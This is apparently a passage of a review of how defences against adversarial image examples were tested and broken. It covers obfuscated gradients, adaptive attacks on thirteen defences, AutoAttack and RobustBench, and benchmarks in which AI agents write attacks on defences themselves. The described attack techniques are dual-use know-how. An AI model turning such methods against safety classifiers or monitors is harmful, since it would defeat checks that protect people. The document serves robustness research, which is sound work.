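| SAP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 76.7%, at half the limit | 0% |
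| Random resizing and padding* | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend* | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 70% to over 95%, with no limit | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The claims for thermometer encoding, Defense-GAN and cascade training are as Athalye and colleagues reported them.

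An asterisk marks a defence that Athalye and colleagues tested without the adversarial training its designers had used or suggested alongside it. They reported combined results for two defences, and neither combination was more robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against its designers' attack but 30% against BPDA. That is worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack. PixelDefend's best published result at this limit, 70%, also included a form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not make the network more robust. The best results of Xie and colleagues also came from an adversarially trained network, while Guo and colleagues had left the combination for future work.

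The new accuracies can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder, so Defense-GAN's 55% on handwritten digits is not a better result than adversarial training's 47% on colour photographs. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 random test images and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave one particular wrong label, since mistaking a German shepherd for a Dobermann means little among 1,000 classes. On the other two data sets, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label. The 32.8% for random resizing is a percentage of a different set of images, because Xie and colleagues had chosen only images that their networks already classified correctly.

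The two adversarial-training results held up. This method chooses the network's parameters θ to do well on the worst altered version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with a strong iterative attack, so their test was close to the one their critics would use. Later adversarially trained models scored higher on a common test. Cascade training was far less robust, with 16% accuracy under attack, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues at the same limit. But its designers had run a strong attack and reported the low result. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was hard to scale to ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gave limited protection against other kinds.

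### Whether the tests kept to each paper's terms

Athalye and colleagues aimed to test each paper's defence under that paper's own threat model, including its distance measure and limit. They assumed the attacker knew the network, the defence and the distribution of any random numbers, but not the numbers' values.

This is debatable for two of the papers. Guo and colleagues ran their main tests against attackers who had the network but did not know the defence was transforming the images. But they also argued that random transformations with no derivative are hard to attack even for an attacker who knows about them. The new attack contradicts that argument more than their measurements. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that quilting might resist attack better if the attacker lacked full information about the process.

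Ma and colleagues wrote that they did not intend LID as a pure defence. They claimed robustness only to ordinary, low-confidence adversarial examples, which barely cross into the wrong class, and left high-confidence ones to future work. Athalye and colleagues used high-confidence examples made without knowledge of the detector. The detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also varied the confidence of their examples and concluded that the method had limits. They found it ineffective against examples built on a different network. The 5% in the table is a good reason not to rely on LID as a defence, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim.

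A May 2018 version of Song and colleagues' paper, released months after the attack became public, still described adversarial examples for PixelDefend as hard to find and did not mention the attack.

### A correct verdict from a faulty test

The 0% for SAP came from a flawed test. Dhillon, the defence's first author, and Carlini, who wrote the attack code, published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020).

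Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's output over several random runs, but Carlini left this step out when he rebuilt the defence. Without averaging, clean accuracy fell below the published 83%. To restore it, he doubled the number of samples that decide which neurons stay active. This weakened the defence because fewer neurons dropped out.

After Dhillon and Carlini fixed the mistake, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images. They then tried adversarial examples built on the same network without pruning, and 70% of those succeeded. The undefended network's gradients were evidently more useful for the attack, so they used BPDA, with pruning on the forward pass but not the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

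The defence does fail, but the published evidence for this was wrong for two years. A successful attack can mislead if it breaks a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini wrote that the need for a different setting should have alerted Carlini to the error, and that they could find it only because the code for both papers was public. They also warned that BPDA does not always help, since it uses a gradient known to be incorrect and often makes attacks weaker.

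### Five warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack has failed because of bad gradients. None of these results could occur if the attacks were working properly, and most had already appeared in the original papers.

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck. Xie and colleagues' 32.8% came from the one-step fast gradient sign method, while Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack left 62.9%. (The two attacks measure distance differently, which may explain part of the gap.)
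2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. SAP kept 76.7% accuracy against an attack that used its own gradients, but only 50.8% against examples built on the undefended network. Dhillon and colleagues reported both figures and put the difference down to SAP's noisy gradients. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training similarly scored 80% against the white-box attack and 67% against examples built on another model.
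3. **Attacks with no limit do not always succeed.** With no limit, an attack should never fail. Yet when Samangouei and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack this way, it fooled their weakest model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** If 100,000 random changes within the limit include one that fools the model, a search that follows useful gradients should have found one too.
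5. **A larger limit does not help the attacker.** Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. Guo and colleagues noted that the accuracy of quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, and they treated this as a point in its favour.

The first two signs are cheap to check, because the numbers are often already in the paper. Athalye and colleagues also recommended a way to combine several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting the stronger attack gives 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both always wins. They advised taking the best attack for each image before averaging:

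$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where A is the set of attacks and a(x<sub>i</sub>) is the altered image that attack a produces.

### Why passing the checklist proves little

Other researchers began to argue that a defence with none of the five signs must have sound gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers as examples. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case.

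Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a 2019 defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI and tested them against two versions of a ten-step gradient attack. The first used a single noisy gradient at each step. The second averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise, or five for the larger test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy under attack when PNI learns one noise level per layer.

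| Network and limit | Without PNI | With PNI, single gradients | With PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

PNI seemed to improve robustness by up to ten percentage points, but when the attack used averaged gradients, the network with PNI was less robust than the one without it. The same happened in all 16 versions tested, which differed in where the noise was added and how finely the network could adjust it. PNI did raise accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.1% to 82.0% in the second row, so it may have traded some robustness for that gain.

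PNI could pass the checklist because its noise only weakens the gradients. An iterative attack still makes progress and beats a one-step attack, as it did in these experiments, but it does less well than a better attack would. The five signs appear when an attack fails badly, but they can easily be absent when it is ten points too weak, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

Popovic and colleagues recommended adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledged that it might still miss some cases. Averaging specifically addresses randomness, so a defence that weakens gradients in another way would need an attack built for it. A follow-up in 2020 tested defences whose designers had already tried to build such attacks.

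## Thirteen defences that had already tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences with such a test had risen from close to zero in the 2017 study of detectors to a third in the 2018 study, and then to nearly all. They attacked thirteen recent defences and found every one substantially weaker than its designers had claimed. ("Nearly all" is a little generous, since by their own account three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive test.)

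The defences came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose each one to illustrate a different idea and reported on every defence they first selected, so they did not pick them for having failed. But unlike the 2018 result, the failure of all thirteen does not give even a rough failure rate for a whole class of papers. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

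In 2018, Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques to get past obfuscated gradients. This time the existing tools were enough, but designers had used them poorly. Many had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of a network, their k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) function keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

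$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A small shift in the image can change which outputs are among the largest, which makes the network's scores jump. The designers ran gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. They also tried adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network, a method they called the strongest black-box attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for k-WTA alone and 50.0% for k-WTA with adversarial training.

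Two networks trained from different starting weights can differ a lot internally, and adversarial examples made for one often transfer badly to the other. Tramèr and colleagues say even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks are nearly useless for testing a claim of 50% accuracy. The designers had not tried black-box attacks that query the defended model itself.

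Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, which takes small gradient steps and brings the image back within the perturbation limit after each one. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the loss along a line away from an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, though the image changed by at most 0.1%. Because a gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed, they instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% for k-WTA alone and 0.16% for k-WTA with adversarial training.

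The same type of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training and no k-WTA, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all the protection from that training. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

### The Odds Are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's detector adds random noise to an image and watches what happens to the logits. They assumed that noise would disturb an adversarial image more than an ordinary one. If y is the predicted class and i any other class, the detector computes

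$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any i. The term s<sub>1</sub> is large when noise often changes the prediction. The term s<sub>2</sub> is large when the model is unusually confident about the image without noise.

The designers tested their defence adaptively by combining PGD with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients and so seems suited to a noisy defence. The attack still mostly failed, and they claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

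But PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Averaging over the noise lowered s<sub>1</sub> and left s<sub>2</sub> abnormally high. Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack has the opposite problem, because its images lie just inside the wrong class, where confidence is normal but a little noise easily changes the prediction.

An attacker needs an image that looks ordinary on both counts, and the easiest way to get one is to copy an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered image x<sub>t</sub> from another class and searched for an altered x′ with the same logits:

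$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images, or 10% in a version using ten kinds of noise. Adding EOT to the new objective reduced detection to 0%, so the detector was more likely to reject an unaltered photograph than an adversarial one. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

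### Asymmetrical adversarial training

The third example is the most instructive because Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde trained one detector for each class. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to give dogs a high score and images of anything else a low one, even after an attacker has altered them. An ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label can then reject the image.

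The designers wrote an attack specifically for this arrangement. It first made the classifier give a wrong label and then maximised

$$\max_{i \ne y} h_i(x')$$

where y is the correct class and h<sub>i</sub> the score from the detector for class i. In words, it raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the predicted class can reject the image. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat "dog". The attack might spend its whole perturbation limit on raising the score from the "truck" detector, and the "dog" detector would still reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss like this inconsistent: even a perfect search for its maximum could fail to produce a successful attack.

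For each of the nine wrong classes t, they altered the image until the classifier predicted t by a small margin, and then raised only h<sub>t</sub>. They kept the best result across the nine classes. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

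So the defence kept some robustness. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it was unlikely to fall much further. Like the designers' 30% and 55%, their 11% and 37% are still upper bounds on its accuracy under attack.

### Recurring faults

The table covers the other ten defences. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly the same.

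| Defence | Earlier result | New result | Main fault in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers | Attacks failed to reach 0% even at very large limits | Attack succeeds every time | Many loss terms, of which one mattered |
| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels fools it, against 15 with no defence | Attacked the classifier without the defence |
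| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% | Loss unsuited to the network's scores |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity (limit 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps |
| EMPIR, a vote among low- and full-precision networks | 13.5% at a limit of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | No explicit adaptive test |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Attacks with no limit sometimes failed | Attack succeeds every time, with changes 12% larger than with no defence | Unclear, as the attack code was not public |
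| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% with no mixing | Averaged finished attacks, not gradients |
| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% | Ignored randomness within each step |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Best attack succeeded about 32% of the time at a limit of 0.1 | 0%, with no attacks detected | Four-part loss and a non-standard attack |

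Several designers attacked only part of their defence. The Fourier defence compresses an image before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and showed that compression repaired them, but they did not test attacks that took the compression into account. Every step of the compression had a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues could run a standard attack through the whole system. The original claim was also implausible. The designers claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels of an MNIST digit changed, but other researchers had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently.

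An adaptive attack can also fail because it targets every part of a defence at once. Turning a Weakness into a Strength describes a detector that rejects an image if noise changes the model's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. The detector's designers tried to fool the classifier and pass both checks with a single four-term loss, which is very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back towards the original image, using a binary search to find a point that passed both checks.

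Other attacks stopped too early. The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers ran many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of each other and took only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues needed no insight into the defence to break it. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 it was 10%, and with three tries per image it was 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to 0%.

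For defences that use randomness, measured robustness depended on how the attack averaged over it. Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers attacked it several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, but averaging perturbations that fail usually produces another that fails. A single attack that included the random mixing in every step removed nearly all of the apparent gain. ME-Net's designers used a stand-in gradient for the step that rebuilds the image, but they did not average over the random pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues added averaging, accuracy under attack for the version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, again worse than adversarial training alone.

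Some of these faults had left visible signs. Verma and Swami reported that their error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that limit can turn any image uniform grey, so accuracy that high almost certainly means the attack was broken. They cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the limit grew. In the speech defence, attacks with no limit did not always succeed, which was one of the five warning signs from 2018.

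The thirteen cases also suggest a check that the 2018 list lacked. An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence, just as a white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. For one of the Mixup networks, adaptive and non-adaptive attacks gave very similar results. Two of ME-Net's adaptive attacks did much worse than the designers' main attack. The adaptive attacks in both papers were designed for the defences they tested, but they were poor attacks.

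### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that had been run on four of the same defences. On two of them, it only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

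This is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack, and it would apply equally to a human expert who always used the same few tricks. It is weaker against a program that designs a new attack for each defence.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They divided the parts of earlier adaptive attacks into three kinds: attack algorithms with their settings, changes to the network that make it easier to attack (such as deleting a layer or giving it a stand-in gradient), and loss functions. Their tool first looks for a change to the network that helps the attack. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. It runs this search three times, each time on the images for which the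 attacks already chosen have failed.

They tested the tool on 24 models. For ten of them, it found attacks that lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The difference was under 0.1 points on five leading adversarially trained models, so the tool helped most with unusual defences, where human experts had also been most useful.

Two of the thirteen defences allow a direct comparison with the hand-made attacks:

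| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

For k-WTA, Yao and colleagues excluded the type of attack that Tramèr's team had used, to test whether their search could find another effective attack. It found one that came within about two percentage points of the team's result. On a third defence, a detector from a different group, the search used eight attacks in sequence and reduced accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% under the designers' own best attack.

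The result depends heavily on how long the search runs. Yao and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained k-WTA network at half the usual perturbation limit. Its accuracy was 63.56% with their normal time limit of three seconds per image for each attack, but 17.70% with 30 seconds. Stopping after the shorter search would have overestimated the defence's accuracy by at least 45.86 percentage points.

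People had also invented all the parts, some of which came from Tramèr and colleagues' paper. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that they had automated only part of the process, and they thought fully automated methods could not yet produce truly new attacks.

### AutoAdvExBench

Language-model agents can in principle do more, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they succeed without human help. An agent gets the paper describing a defence, the defence's code, a working way to run the model, and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of those images, with changes no larger than 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST.

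They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions of known defences from a Google self-study course, written to be easy to analyse.

The main score is the share of *defences* that the agent defeats. A defence counts as defeated if its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy, regardless of what its designers claimed. For a defence with 90% clean accuracy, the threshold is 45%. If its designers correctly reported 44% robust accuracy, an attack that confirms their figure counts as a success. If they wrongly reported 80%, an attack that lowers it to 46% counts as a failure, even though it refutes their claim. The score therefore measures how well agents attack, not the share of papers that were wrong.

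The agents worked through four tasks: run the model, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that to an iterative attack. Of the 51 real defences, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It most often got stuck converting awkward code, before it reached the part that requires ideas about attacks. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. Defences with obfuscated gradients did pose a problem of attack design, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix for them.

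The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), added Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents:

| Agent | Simplified defences defeated | Real defences defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the simplified code, but Opus 4 defeated more than twice as many real defences. Testing only on simplified code would have hidden most of Opus 4's improvement.

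The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defences from 2020. In the preprint, agents defeated k-WTA and Mixup inference but not the other four. Their best attack on k-WTA left 2.0% accuracy, close to the hand-made attack's result. Their best attack on error-correcting codes left 62.9%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to below 5%. The hand-made attacks had been public for almost five years by then, and Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the paper with the published attack did not significantly improve its success rate. The agents evidently had difficulty turning the published ideas into working code.

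These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), a newer study of attacks on language models, AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, though they did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Agents can therefore already do some of the design work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do, at least when they can build on people's earlier attacks.

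## AutoAttack and RobustBench as a common test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and scores from different attacks are hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that anyone could run on almost any image classifier. They intended it as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

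### Four attacks with fixed settings

PGD, the standard iterative attack, uses a manually chosen step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, starting at twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if the search has stopped improving. After halving the step size, it continues from the best image found so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

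PGD's other weakness is its loss. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, depends on the model's probabilities, so its gradient vanishes when the logits are very large, as they were in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein added a loss that divides one gap between logits by another, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

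Here z<sub>y</sub> is the logit of the correct class, and z<sub>π1</sub> and z<sub>π3</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so inflated logits no longer stop the attack. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.16% with a targeted form of the new loss.

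AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes the model considers most likely.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

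Three of AutoAttack's four attacks failed badly on at least one model. At worst, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did, Square Attack left it 70 points higher, and FAB left it 59 points higher. The largest gap for the DLR version of Auto-PGD was under 12 points.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since one success within the limit shows that it isn't. Athalye and colleagues had recommended counting image by image, which matters even when two attacks are about equally strong. On one model, the DLR attack left 29.73% accuracy and FAB left 29.10%, but all four attacks together left 26.93% because they fooled some different images.

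### Forty-nine models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points, and the original test had restarted its attack 180 times. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. In nine further tests of randomised defences, it was lower than reported every time, and by more than 10 points in seven.

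Most of the published figures for these 49 models were somewhat too high, and about a quarter were far too high. Some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the failure rate applies only to defences that outsiders could obtain.

Those errors were large enough to reverse rankings. The table compares the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with four later variants. One uses extra unlabelled images, and the others are feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

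| Training method | Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Original adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

According to the published figures, all four variants beat the original method by more than 11 points. Only the one with extra images actually did, so a researcher who trusted those figures would have built on the wrong idea.

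### What RobustBench fixes, excludes and flags

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. It limits perturbations to 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, and to 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The attacker has white-box access. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the designers' own tests, and each entry needs a public paper.

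They exclude three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those using thermometer encoding;
- models that use randomness when classifying;
- models that run an optimisation loop for each image, as Defense-GAN does.

These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argued that no standard test was reliable for such defences and a trustworthy ranking mattered more than a complete one. They acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard. A defence missing from it may be weak, or may be of a kind that AutoAttack can't test properly.

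AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Such a drop is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients listed in 2018. The rule came from a k-Winners-Take-All network whose designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it further to 7.40%.

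The RobustBench leaderboard has two robustness columns, one for accuracy under AutoAttack and one for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. It ranks models by this lowest accuracy, which can fall when someone submits a better attack.

### From 44% to 74% in six years

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows real progress. These are the main steps in the record, by year of publication:

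| Year | Network | Extra training images | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
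| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width. All these models use some form of adversarial training. The 2024 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was still at the top in April 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024, so newer work may have beaten the record without being submitted.

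Among entries that used neither extra photographs nor synthetic images, the best one with the same WideResNet-34-10 design as the 2018 model scores 58.04%, so better training methods account for about 14 points of the 30-point gain. The other 16 or so came with extra data, larger networks and more computation, though methods also kept improving.

Extra training data alone made a large difference. In 2020, one team's WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% when trained without extra images and 65.87% when trained with them. Since then, the best score without any extra images has risen by less than one point, to 58.09%.

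Part of Bartoldson and colleagues' three-point gain came from using computation more efficiently. They found that the earlier record network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same training budget, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier one. They needed a larger budget to reach 73.71%.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 models averaged 87.49% on these images, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The 2024 record holder reaches 93.68%, but the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

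### The remaining gap to people

To find out whether more data and computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on data sets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted a formula of the kind that other researchers use to predict the performance of language models:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

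L is the loss under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. It predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation.

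People also seem to reach about 90%. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%. According to the formula, a network would need about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations of training to match that. This is more than a hundred million times what the record network used, and would take 25,000 modern AI chips around 3,000 years.

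The exact figure is very uncertain, because the team extrapolated far beyond any network they trained and assumed that training methods would stay the same. It is still good evidence that scaling up current methods will not be enough.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that RobustBench's limit on changes to an image does not always preserve the image's correct label, as it is meant to. They judged 727 of the 2,629 altered images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. An image counted as valid if one person identified it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and the language model GPT-4) identified it correctly at any confidence level.

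Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The invalid images explain why nobody should expect a score of 100%, but not why networks do worse than people. The human scores come from a small sample of three raters on the same team, and the images were designed to fool the network rather than the raters. People might score lower on images designed to fool them.

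### Add-ons that seemed to improve robustness

AutoAttack can also overestimate defences that meet all of RobustBench's conditions. Several entries on the leaderboard take an existing network and add a component to it. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small deviations from the average activity inside the network. SODEF adds a block based on differential equations. Both seemed to help until someone tried attacks suited to them:

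| Add-on and original network | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 71.07% network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| SODEF on the 2021 record holder | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

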